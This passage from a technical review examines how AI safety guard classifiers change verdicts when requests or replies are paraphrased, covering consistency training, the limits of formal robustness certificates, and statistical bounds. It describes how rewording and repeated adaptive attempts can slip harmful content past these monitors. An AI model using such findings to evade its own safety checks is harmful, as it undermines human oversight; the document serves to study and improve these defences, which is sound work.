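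Pinneri and Louizos also wrote paraphrases by hand, including 19 ways of declining to answer. All 19 are harmless, so it matters little whether they mean exactly the same thing. The larger Llama Guard gave most of them average scores above 0.95, but its score also depends on the user's request, and with some requests it fell sharply. For 14 of the 19 refusals, the largest drop from the original wording was at least 0.79, enough to take a score near 1 well below 0.5. The score for "I suggest we move the conversation in a safer direction" dropped by as much as 0.94.

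### Training a guard to be consistent

To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned each guard on sets of paraphrases without human labels. They computed one target score *p̂* for each set from the guard's own scores *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>*, then trained the guard to minimise the average distance from it:

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\,p_i - \hat{p}\,|$$

Using the mean as the target caused the drift towards "safe" mentioned earlier. It also left some models with no replies in the confidently unsafe bin and lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, by about 1% on average. Accuracy was no better with the median.

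Their "skew-aware" target is a percentile of the paraphrases' scores, chosen according to how skewed the scores are. To measure skew, they convert each score to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and compare the distances from the median to the two quartiles. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th.

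For example, suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.55, so training towards it would teach the guard to pass all five. Because the two high scores skew the set, the rule sets the target at 0.30 instead, and the guard learns to flag all five. But if most paraphrases of a harmful reply score as safe and one correctly scores as unsafe, training will tend to remove the correct verdict.

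The next table shows results for paraphrases of the same kind as those used in training. Pinneri and Louizos report "Average flip rate" as their main result. The last two columns sort the replies into two bins, divided at 0.5, instead of three.

| Guard model | BeaverTails accuracy | Average flip rate | Flip rate, scored unsafe | Flip rate, scored safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 72.5% → 74.5% | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
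| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 68.7% → 72.0% | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 80.8% → 82.9% | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 47.7% → 49.1% | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 48.0% → 49.1% | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

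The average flip rate falls by between 45% and 81%, and accuracy rises for five models and barely changes for the sixth. The smaller ShieldGemma ends up with the lowest average flip rate, but half its verdicts on BeaverTails are wrong.

The average weights the three bins equally, so the two small bins account for two thirds of it. The published post-training averages for the two 8-billion-parameter models also don't match their bins, which average 27.8% for Llama Guard and 5.3% for Granite.

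Flips among replies scored safe became more common after training in five of the six models (last column). Since the great majority of replies are scored safe, the total number of flips may have risen. By the same rough calculation as above, the smaller Llama Guard changed its verdict on about 52 replies before training and 77 after. It also flagged more than twice as many original replies after training, which suggests that more scores were near the threshold and may partly explain the increase.

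Flip rates by bin can also change while every verdict stays the same. Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident scores, divides the log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69, which is still safe but now in the ambiguous bin. For the smaller ShieldGemma, scaling cut the average flip rate from 35.0% to 1.0%. Pinneri and Louizos point out that scaling cannot add or remove a flip at a threshold of 0.5, and the flip rates on either side of 0.5 stayed at 63.6% and 0.8%. The average fell because the ambiguous bin filled with safe replies that rarely flip. The three-bin rates are therefore poor for comparing guards whose scores are spread differently, including the same guard before and after training.

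Pinneri and Louizos also tested the trained guards on four styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, flip rates in the confidently unsafe bin fell for all six models. In the confidently safe bin, they fell for three models and rose for the other three. The rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite. Before training, rates in this bin ranged from 6.5% to 49.4%, so the figure of under 1% holds only for milder rewording.

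### Reworded requests

A guard that screens requests before the chatbot answers has the same problem. In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) looked for contradictory refusals of harmless prompts. They took 2,000 prompts from three public collections, generated five rewordings of each and kept those that passed automatic checks, which gave 10,724 prompts. They ran these through nine language models and two small prompt-screening classifiers.

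The study's headline measure is a confusion rate rather than a flip rate. For each refused prompt, the study takes the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings and scores how differently the model processes the refused and accepted texts, based on its token vectors, word probabilities and overall uncertainty. The confusion rate is the share of refusals with an average score of at least 0.75.

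Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but Mistral's confusion rate was 40.9% and Qwen's was 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that models with similar refusal rates can behave very differently. The contrast is partly due to the cut-off of 0.75, because Mistral's underlying scores averaged 0.737, just below it, and Qwen's averaged 0.670. A high score also means that the model processed the two texts differently, which is weak evidence that they mean the same.

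The results for the two classifiers are even harder to interpret. One rejected 97.2% of the prompts and the other 2.4%, yet every rejection by either counted as confused at a lower cut-off of 0.60. All nine language models averaged well above 0.60, so this cut-off hardly separates anything. The stricter classifier accepted only 303 prompts, so the nearest accepted prompt may often have been about something else. We also can't tell from the refusal counts how often verdicts flip. Mistral's 499 refusals could be spread over 499 groups of rewordings, about a quarter of the total, or they could cover every wording in far fewer groups, in which case no verdicts would flip.

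Better-controlled evidence comes from guards that supervise AI agents. Such a guard reads the user's request and the agent's work so far, then decides whether to allow the next action, such as sending an email. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 such guards on 1,220 actions that followed from 58 requests. The study changed only the request, using six kinds of English rewording: typos, four styles written by a language model, and one paraphrase by a person. As a control, it included a version that changed only the spaces. A person read every English version.

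The table gives the share of verdicts that differed from those for the original request, for five of the guards.

| Guard | Only spaces changed | Human paraphrase | Turkish translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| TS-Guard, 7.6B | 4.5% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| ShieldAgent, 7B | 1.6% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

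Averaged over the six rewordings, general-purpose models changed their verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than in the control, where only the spaces changed. The largest difference for any model was 3.5 points, for ShieldAgent, which was built specifically to judge agents. TS-Guard changed its verdict 6.4% of the time after rewording, but this can't all be attributed to the paraphrase because changing only the spaces produced 4.5%. For most guards, translation had a larger effect than English rewording.

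These rates are far below the 35.7% to 75% for confidently unsafe replies, but the two aren't directly comparable, because these rates compare one rewording at a time and include all actions, not just those the guard would block. Llama Guard's rough overall rates, 1.3% and 3%, are much closer to the agent guards' rates. A paraphrase should also affect the agent guards less, since the request is only part of their input. Gemini gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, so its perfect consistency isn't evidence that it understands paraphrases.

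Wording can matter much more when it affects how plainly a request states its aim. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that flag rates depend strongly on this even when the intent is the same, and that training a guard on several wordings of both harmful and harmless requests reduces the difference in flag rates.

Studies of chatbots' own replies report more instability. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models five wordings of each of 115 requests that could serve good or bad ends. On average, 25.4% of the sets received a mixture of safe and unsafe replies. Most of the models ran at their default settings, which normally include some randomness in word choice, so part of this instability is unrelated to how the requests were worded.

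In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters five times on each of 876 harmful prompts, without changing the wording. Another model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. With randomness at its highest setting, 13% to 24% of the prompts received different labels across the five runs. With randomness off, 5% to 12% did, partly because the labeling was inconsistent. The prompts and labels differ from those in *OpenSafeIntent*, so the figures can't be subtracted, but the share of mixed sets due to wording is probably well below 25.4%.

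The labelling model is also sensitive to the wording of its instructions. The 2026 study *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* rephrased those instructions, left the replies unchanged, and found that the measured share of harmful replies moved by 10.8 percentage points on average.

### Who decides that two texts mean the same

A flip is an error only if the correct verdict is the same for both texts. In their main experiment, Pinneri and Louizos relied on Qwen 1.5 4B both to write the paraphrases and to judge whether they were equivalent to the originals. They tested its judgment on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting pairs rated 4 or higher as equivalent. Only 64% of the pairs Qwen accepted were equivalent by this standard, and it accepted only 57% of the equivalent pairs. Keeping only its most confident answers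 raised the first figure to 92% but lowered the second to 6.5%.

The 64% figure probably makes the paraphrases look worse than they are. Only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, whereas most paraphrases written by a model should be. Suppose 90% of Qwen's rewordings are good. If it wrongly accepts flawed ones as often as it did in the test, about 10% of the time, only 2% of the accepted paraphrases will be flawed. But flawed paraphrases are usually close in meaning to the original, so they are harder to spot than unrelated sentences. If Qwen accepts half of the flawed ones, the share rises to 9%. One flawed paraphrase is enough to register a flip, and with ten paraphrases per reply, 18% of sets would contain at least one in the first case and 61% in the second.

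Some of Pinneri and Louizos's examples suggest that this happens. The larger Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in." a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access." a score of 0.90, but the second sentence excludes only people without permission. In another pair, a formal statement that some people are required to return to their national jurisdictions scored 0.50, while "They should go back to their own country." scored 0.02. The second is a familiar hostile slogan, so a moderator could reasonably treat the two differently. Errors of this kind probably inflate the unsafe column most, since a language model asked to reword a hateful sentence may well soften it.

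Other errors cause flips to be missed. A judge that rejects 43% of equivalent pairs probably rejects those whose wording differs most, and these may be the paraphrases most likely to change a verdict. The label flip rate also doesn't count cases where a rewording makes a harmless reply harmful and the guard still passes it.

Anonto and colleagues used a weaker check, the same cosine similarity cut-off of 0.60 as Casadio and colleagues, and reported no human review of the paraphrases. In *OpenSafeIntent*, people checked the intent and topic of the main prompts, but not whether the paraphrases were equivalent.

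Stricter checks on paraphrases are practical. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of decision-making in language models, had one model rewrite 285 prompts and two models from other developers judge the results independently. The judges assessed both whether the meaning was the same and whether the wording had really changed. The researchers kept 262 rewrites, read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. A sample of 50 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

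Human review does not always settle which verdict is right, because people's own judgements of harm are unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were and found that excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A guard should still give equivalent wordings of such prompts the same verdict, but if it changes its verdict, the change does not show which one was wrong.

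## Why a certified region does not cover the paraphrases of a request

Guard models change some of their verdicts when a request is reworded, and none of the certificates described so far would have ruled that out. The table compares the main cases, and its last column gives what is known about wordings not used to build the region.

| Case | What varied | Part verified | Region | New wordings covered |
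|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Words swapped for synonyms | Whole small network | Box around the word vectors | Only those in the substitution lists |
| Shi and colleagues | The vectors of one or two words | Whole transformer, one to three layers | Ball around each vector | Not measured |
| Du and colleagues | The vector of one word | Whole recurrent network | Cube around the vector | Probably none |
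| Kumar and colleagues | Added tokens | None, since the proof holds for any classifier | Every text made by adding up to *d* tokens to the request | None that alter the request itself |
| Casadio and colleagues | Whole-sentence rewordings | Network with 128 ReLUs after the encoder | Boxes in 30 dimensions | 48% of generated rewordings of robot questions, mostly in boxes without a certificate |
| safeNLP | Whole-sentence rewordings | The same kind of network | The same kind of box | Not measured in the competition |
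| Kezins and colleagues | Harmful statements | Linear head | Boxes in up to 4,096 dimensions | 23% of new statements for Llama 3.1 8B, but no set of boxes passed |

The verifier analysed a whole network only when the permitted changes were narrow, and it analysed only the last few layers when whole sentences could vary. None of the studies in the table measured how many independently worded requests fall inside a certified region.

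### The missing premise

Let *s* be a harmful request and write *s*′ ≡ *s* if the text *s*′ means the same. With *E* for the encoder and *f* for the head, the property that a user of the classifier wants is

$$\forall s' \equiv s:\quad f(E(s')) > \tau$$

A solver cannot work with this statement, because it needs a region that someone has written as constraints on numbers, usually linear ones. It proves a statement of the form

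$$\forall x:\quad A x \le c \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) > \tau$$

where the matrix *A* and the vector *c* hold the constraints. For the two-input network from the section on exact solvers, the certified box of radius 0.3 has four of them: *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least 0.7 and at most 1.3, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is at least 0.2 and at most 0.8.

The second statement implies the first only if the embedding of every paraphrase *s*′ lies inside the region, that is, *A E*(*s*′) ≤ *c*. The solver does not check this premise, because its input contains the head and the constraints but no encoder or sentences.

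Suppose the request with embedding (1, 0.5) has a paraphrase with embedding (1.2, 0.1). The hidden units take the values 1.3 and 1.1, so the score is 1.3 − 1.1 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the classifier lets the paraphrase through. The certificate is still correct, because it applies only where *x*<sub>2</sub> is at least 0.2, and the paraphrase has an *x*<sub>2</sub> of 0.1.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) give an example in *The King is Naked*. If a sentiment classifier is robust to word substitutions in "the movie was good", it gives "the film was nice" the same label, but it is not guaranteed to give that label to "an enjoyable thriller".

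### How far a region can grow

A box of radius 0.4 would include the paraphrase at (1.2, 0.1), but the solver would correctly return SAT because the classifier misses that paraphrase. To get a certificate for the larger box, the developer would have to change the classifier.

Even a classifier that makes no mistakes limits the size of the region. Every point in a region certified as harmful must score above τ, and a correct classifier scores harmless sentences at or below τ, so the region can't contain the embedding of a harmless sentence. In the example, (1.2, 0.1) might be the embedding of a harmless question instead of a paraphrase. The score of −0.1 would then be right, but the solver's output would be the same.

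If the classifier does flag the harmless sentence, the region can extend past it, but the certificate then covers a false alarm. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the equivalent error on images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They examined a classifier of handwritten digits that had certificates for 87% of its test images. Each certificate guaranteed that the classifier would give the image's original, correct label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits by hand within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these images. The proofs were sound, but the regions were so large that the correct label changed inside them.

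A box can fail verification where a tighter shape around the same points would pass, because the box has corners that the tighter shape leaves out. In the two-input network, the points (1, 0.2) and (0, 0.4) both score 0.1, so the classifier flags both. The smallest box around them also contains the corner (0, 0.2), which takes *x*<sub>1</sub> from one point and *x*<sub>2</sub> from the other. At that corner the first hidden unit is 0.2 and the second is 0, so the score is −0.1. The box therefore gets no certificate, even if no sentence has an embedding near the corner.

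A region of a different shape can contain both points without the corner. The network flags a point exactly when *x*<sub>2</sub> > 0.15 and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> > 0.3, so the region with *x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0.16 and *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 0.31 can be certified. These constraints are linear, so a MILP solver can handle them as easily as a box. But no certified region of any shape can contain the paraphrase at (1.2, 0.1), because the network does not flag it.

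La Malfa and Kwiatkowska describe a related obstacle for convex regions, which contain every point on the line between any two of their points. A small patch of failing vectors, which may not correspond to any word, can stop such a region from growing even though texts beyond the patch would pass. Non-convex regions could go around the patch, but they take much more computation, and La Malfa and Kwiatkowska write that nobody uses them in practice.

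### What the encoder would have to do

For one certified region to cover every paraphrase of a request, the embeddings of all the paraphrases must fit into a shape that contains no correctly passed harmless sentence. What this demands of the encoder depends on the shape:

- For a ball around the request, every paraphrase must lie nearer to the request than any such harmless sentence does.
- For a box, each harmless sentence must differ from all the paraphrases in the same direction on at least one coordinate, with a value below the lowest or above the highest of theirs.
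- For a convex region of any shape, no harmless embedding may be a weighted average of the paraphrases' embeddings.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since the head must also flag everything else in the region. Balls and boxes are both convex, so an encoder that meets either of the first two conditions also meets the third. The condition for a ball is easy to test because it involves only distances.

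Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a version of it for two general-purpose encoders. For each text *x*, a language model wrote a list *P* of rewordings with the same meaning and a list *C* of small edits that changed the meaning, such as a negation or a different name. Three other models checked the lists. The condition holds if the nearest meaning-changing edit is further away than the furthest rewording:

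$$\min_{x' \in C} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert^2 \;-\; \max_{x' \in P} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

On 209 short questions, with 25 rewordings and 15 edits planned for each, it held for 30% of the questions with one encoder and 20% with the other. More rewordings or edits could have lowered these figures but not raised them. Koomullil attributes the result to encoders responding mainly to the words, since a negation changes only one or two words of a short question, while a good paraphrase may change most of them. Requests to a chatbot can have the same problem. "How do I get into my neighbour's wifi?" shares most of its words with "How do I keep my neighbour out of my wifi?" but few with "Ways to use next door's internet without the password".

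The type of rewording made a large difference. With the better encoder, the condition held for 97% of questions when the rewordings changed only details such as spacing and punctuation and the edits swapped a name. It held for 45% when the rewordings were full paraphrases and the edits changed a single attribute, such as a date.

On 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens, the condition held for all 64 with one encoder and 63 with the other. The meaning-changing edits may have been large, though, which would make this result less encouraging for long prompts than it seems. The median gap with the better encoder was 0.39, so for a typical paragraph even the nearest edit had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.8 to the original. Changing one word in a paragraph of that length would normally move the embedding much less.

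A somewhat weaker condition than Koomullil's is enough for a safety classifier. Replacing the tiger in a request with a lion changes the meaning but not the correct verdict, so the region can include both requests. It has to exclude only edits that turn a harmful request into a harmless one. An encoder trained to detect harm may also separate harmful requests from their harmless edits better than a general-purpose encoder.

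*Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that any encoder of this type places all paraphrases together. Deng tested whether the similarity of two embeddings can distinguish pairs of sentences with the same meaning from pairs with different meanings, such as "The teacher thanked the student" and "The student thanked the teacher", when both kinds of pair share nearly all their words. For most encoders built for this purpose, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. When a language model with at least 1.5 billion parameters read both sentences together, a simple probe of its internal state reached an AUC of about 0.90 to 0.96.

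A region in embedding space has to rely on the first kind of comparison, because the encoder processes each text separately. Training raised the three encoders' AUC on this kind of pair to between 0.87 and 0.93, but their AUC on pairs of questions from a different dataset fell from between 0.81 and 0.83 to between 0.69 and 0.74. This suggests that closeness in embedding space is weak evidence that two texts have the same meaning. It does not show that harmful and harmless requests overlap to the same extent, because Deng chose difficult pairs and did not test guard models.

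### Listing the paraphrases

A developer can avoid the encoder's errors by defining the region from a list of known paraphrases. The premise then holds by construction, but the developer could instead run the classifier on each paraphrase, which tests the encoder as well as the head.

Koomullil's certificate for retrieval systems, for example, concerns a threshold on the similarity between a query and a stored document. If the query's similarity exceeds the threshold by more than the distance from the query to its furthest listed rewording, every listed rewording also passes. A proof assistant checks the certificate, but computing that distance requires the embedding of every listed rewording. With those embeddings, one could calculate each similarity exactly instead of relying on a bound.

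A proof can cover a list of variants too long to test one by one, such as the versions of a film review made by swapping in synonyms. But a list that long has to come from a short set of rules for editing the text, and no such set produces every way of making the same request.

The developer could also draw a region around the listed paraphrases and hope that it catches the unlisted ones. For a box, the calculation is the same as for the box around Llama's harmful records. If the axes are independent, a box around *n* listed paraphrases in *d* dimensions contains a new one from the same source with probability

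$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{n+1}\right)^{d}$$

A box in 30 dimensions needs about 570 listed paraphrases of a single request to contain 90% of new ones, and a box in 4,096 dimensions needs about 78,000. A box that holds that many paraphrases is also wide, which makes a certificate harder to get.

The convex hull wastes less space but needs far more points. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that with fewer points than dimensions, a new point almost never lies in the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball, the hull starts to contain new points only at around 2<sup>*d*/2</sup>/*d* samples. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 10<sup>613</sup> samples.

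The problem would remain even if rewording moved the embedding in only a few ways. Balestriero and colleagues simulated points along a single curve, where one number is enough to specify each point's position. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve.

### No agreed definition of the same meaning

The symbol ≡ in the wanted property also needs a definition before anyone can prove the property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identified this as a general problem, because formal verification depends on a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do, and such statements are harder to write for AI systems than for ordinary programs. Research has mostly avoided the difficulty. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), it has concentrated on a narrow class of properties, mainly local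 robustness, and the standard file format for properties reflects that focus.

A solver can't detect that a property was badly chosen. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and Henniger, 2026) studies this problem in software and mathematics, where language models increasingly write the specifications. They point out that a proof of a narrower property than the one requested passes every automatic check. In those fields a correct formal version of the requirement usually exists, even if the model failed to write it, but there is no accepted formal version of "every request that means the same as this one".

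Linguists do not agree on an informal definition of a paraphrase either. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) finds none that is universally accepted, and those it collects range from texts with the same meaning in different words to sentences that appear in similar contexts. *Paraphrase Identification with Deep Learning* (2022) describes several ways to make the idea more precise. One treats two texts as equivalent if a reader can infer each from the other. Another compares how words are distributed and treats sentences as equivalent if they share many words in similar contexts. But sentences can share all their words and still differ in meaning, like the two about the teacher and the student.

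Definitions based on logic come closest to what a solver needs. *Reluctant Paraphrase* defines two sentences as paraphrases if one is true in every possible world where the other is true. It considers only declarative sentences, but most requests to a chatbot are questions or commands. For example, "How do I buy a tiger in America?" is neither true nor false, so the definition does not apply to it.

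Taken literally, the definition is also too broad. It counts "Someone bought a tiger" and "Someone bought an animal" as paraphrases because one implies the other. The same is true of "Someone bought an animal" and "Someone bought a goldfish", so two paraphrases lead from the tiger sentence to the goldfish sentence. Any definition that accepts approximate sameness risks such chains, like the synonyms that connected "good" to "bad". Stopping them requires a cut-off, and which texts fall within it depends on the starting wording.

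Requiring paraphrases to have exactly the same meaning avoids the chains but leaves almost nothing to certify. Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024), in *What's Mine becomes Yours*, note that texts are usually fully equivalent only when their wording is practically identical, and that some scholars deny that two different sentences can ever be fully equivalent. They therefore use a looser definition, in which two texts need only be roughly equivalent in a given situation. Under this definition, "That book is mine" and "That book is yours" are paraphrases if two different people say them about the same book, but not if one person says both.

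Wegmann and colleagues asked trained annotators to find paraphrases that depend on context in 600 exchanges from news interviews. The annotators' agreement was between 0.19 and 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one exchange, the guest said that maybe the money would help and the host replied that it couldn't hurt. Nine of the 20 annotators called this a paraphrase. Wegmann and colleagues attribute the low agreement to pairs for which both answers are plausible. Paraphrases are harder to judge in interviews than in isolated sentences, but conversations with a chatbot depend on context in the same way.

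Context can also decide what a single word means. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) notes that "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about withdrawing money but not in one about a river. The paraphrases of a message therefore can't be fully specified without the conversation before it. After a discussion of tigers, "Where can I get one?" makes the same request as the earlier examples, but on its own it doesn't show what the user wants to get.

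A safety policy may also need a broader relation than any of these. The annotation guidelines in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) treat "I want some fresh air" and "Could you open the window?" as non-paraphrases, although a speaker can use either to get the window opened. For a safety classifier, the shared purpose is often what matters. For example, someone who writes "I'd love a tiger at home and I live in Texas" may want the same answer as someone who asks where to buy a tiger.

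Requiring the classifier to flag every text that the policy forbids would avoid the need to define sameness of meaning, but it would require a formal definition of "forbidden", which would itself be a perfect safety classifier. Tramèr and colleagues prove a similar result for distances. If a distance always places inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels, then one labelled example of each class is enough to classify any new input correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

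La Malfa and Kwiatkowska openly accept this dependence. They define robustness to a linguistic rule, such as negation, using an "oracle" that is always right about the task and rejects texts that don't belong to it. In practice, people would act as the oracle. Their definition also replaces "for all" with an average, requiring the classifier's accuracy on the texts the rule generates to be at most slightly lower than on the original. This kind of robustness is therefore measured on samples rather than proved with a solver.

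### Verifying the encoder as well

If a future verifier could analyse an entire guard model exactly, several of the obstacles would disappear. The region could be a set of texts, which would exclude artificial corners and vectors that correspond to no sentence. A counterexample would be an actual request that developers could read and add to the training data. If the encoder gave a harmful and a harmless request nearly the same embedding, the verifier would find the resulting error, which would otherwise remain undetected inside a box.

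The solver would still need to know which texts belong to the region. A list leads back to ordinary testing, and a set of rules leads back to edits. A third option is to let a second model decide. If *M*(*s*, *s*′) is a paraphrase detector's score for two texts and *m* is its cut-off, the property becomes

$$\forall s':\quad M(s, s') \ge m \;\Rightarrow\; f(E(s')) > \tau$$

This is a precise statement about two networks, and Deng's results suggest that a detector that reads both texts together would be much better than a comparison of embeddings. But the detector would still accept some texts that aren't paraphrases and reject some that are. A solver searches all possible texts, including gibberish, so it would probably find one that the detector wrongly accepts and the classifier correctly passes, and return SAT although the classifier had made no mistake. If it returned UNSAT, the proof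 would not cover any real paraphrase that the detector rejects. Verifying the encoder would therefore remove the errors that come from geometry, but it would still require a definition of when two texts mean the same thing.

### Better regions and more consistent classifiers

The semantic subspaces of Casadio and colleagues address the problem of shape, and they did better than cubes of similar size. But a subspace can't be certified if it contains a paraphrase that the classifier gets wrong. The method also relies on a program that generates rewordings, rather than on a definition of when two requests mean the same thing. If the program never produces a certain way of asking, the subspace includes that wording only by luck.

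Consistency training changes the classifier instead of the region. If training moves the paraphrase at (1.2, 0.1) above the threshold, a larger region may qualify for a certificate. However, the guards that Pinneri and Louizos trained still changed verdicts under paraphrase, and some became less consistent on styles not seen in training.

One of their examples shows that closer scores do not guarantee the same verdict. The larger Llama Guard gave a statement against displaying the Mexican flag in the United States a safety score of 0.21, and the same statement in pirate talk a score of 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The gap had shrunk from 0.64 to 0.12, but the two texts had swapped sides of the 0.5 cut-off, so their verdicts still differed.

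### Rewriting requests into a standard form

A developer could also have a language model rewrite each request into a fixed form, such as "action: buy; object: tiger; place: United States", and show the classifier only this form. If *C* is the rewriting step, two requests *s* and *s*′ can receive different verdicts only if *C*(*s*) and *C*(*s*′) differ. The flip rate therefore cannot exceed the rate at which paraphrases are rewritten into different forms.

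This would make the classifier itself easy to check. With 50 actions, 2,000 objects and 10 places, there would be a million possible forms, and a developer could run the classifier on all of them. No solver would be needed, and the result would be complete for that part of the system.

The difficulty then lies in the rewriting step, which must give all paraphrases the same form. This is the original problem again, now for a language model that no current verifier can handle. An attacker would target this step, for instance with "big striped cat", which the model might record as a house cat. The form also drops information. If it has no field for the purpose of a request, a zoo's enquiry and a private buyer's become identical, and the classifier gives both the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. Jia and colleagues did not give all synonyms one vector because that would lose information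 in a similar way.

### Statistical guarantees

A developer who gives up on "for all" can still get a guarantee about "most". Suppose that a source of paraphrases, such as a language model with fixed instructions, produces texts at random, and that a fraction *q* of them would change the classifier's verdict. The chance that *n* independent paraphrases contain no flip is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest flip rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

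$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of 300 paraphrases flips the verdict, the limit *q*<sub>max</sub> is 0.99%. If one does, it rises to about 1.6%. Getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 paraphrases without a flip. The calculation uses only the classifier's verdicts, so it works for a guard model of any size and accounts for the encoder.

The lower limit stays at zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes for samples without harmful outputs. A clean result therefore doesn't show that a classifier never flips. A classifier that flips on one paraphrase in 1,000 would pass the test of 300 about 74% of the time.

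The bound's scope also depends on how the developer draws the sample. If all 300 paraphrases are of one request, the bound applies only to that request. If each is of a different request, the bound applies to the average over requests, and the classifier may still fail on every paraphrase of a few requests.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this type of bound to choose instructions for a general-purpose language model that serves as a safety classifier. The bound is on the share of attacks that the classifier misses, rather than the flip rate. One of the paper's methods writes 20 versions of the instructions, tests them on the same labelled attacks, and keeps only those whose upper bound is below a target. Because one of the 20 versions could pass by luck, each has to meet a stricter standard. In the example above,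 this correction would double the bound from 0.99% to about 2%.

Every version certified for detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack it) also met its target on separate test data. The targets were loose, allowing 10% to 30% of attacks to be missed, and stricter ones could mean blocking many harmless inputs. In one test with a 10% target, the instructions chosen for the detector led it to miss 2% of attacks but block 42% of harmless inputs.

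*BEAVER* (2025) combines proof and sampling in a different way. It computes guaranteed bounds on a language model's behaviour for each prompt, then draws prompts at random and applies the same binomial statistics to the results. It counts prompts it cannot settle as not risky, so it gives a lower limit on the share of risky prompts and cannot show that a model is safe.

All these guarantees apply only to paraphrases from the source that supplied the sample. Pinneri and Louizos found that ordinary paraphrases changed the larger Llama Guard's verdict at least once for 0.25% of the replies it had confidently rated safe, while paraphrases in four unusual styles did so for 6.5%. A bound calculated from the ordinary paraphrases would have been badly wrong for the unusual ones.

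People who want to evade a classifier choose their wording deliberately, and they can try again. If the true flip rate were 0.99%, someone who tried 100 random paraphrases would have a 63% chance of finding one that gets through, and someone who learned from each failure would probably need fewer. Jawad and colleagues state that their certificate does not cover attackers who adapt. When they allowed up to 100 attempts per attack, instructions from one standard optimisation method let about 80% of attacks through. Their own strictest version let through at most 7%, but they report this as a test result, not as part of the guarantee.
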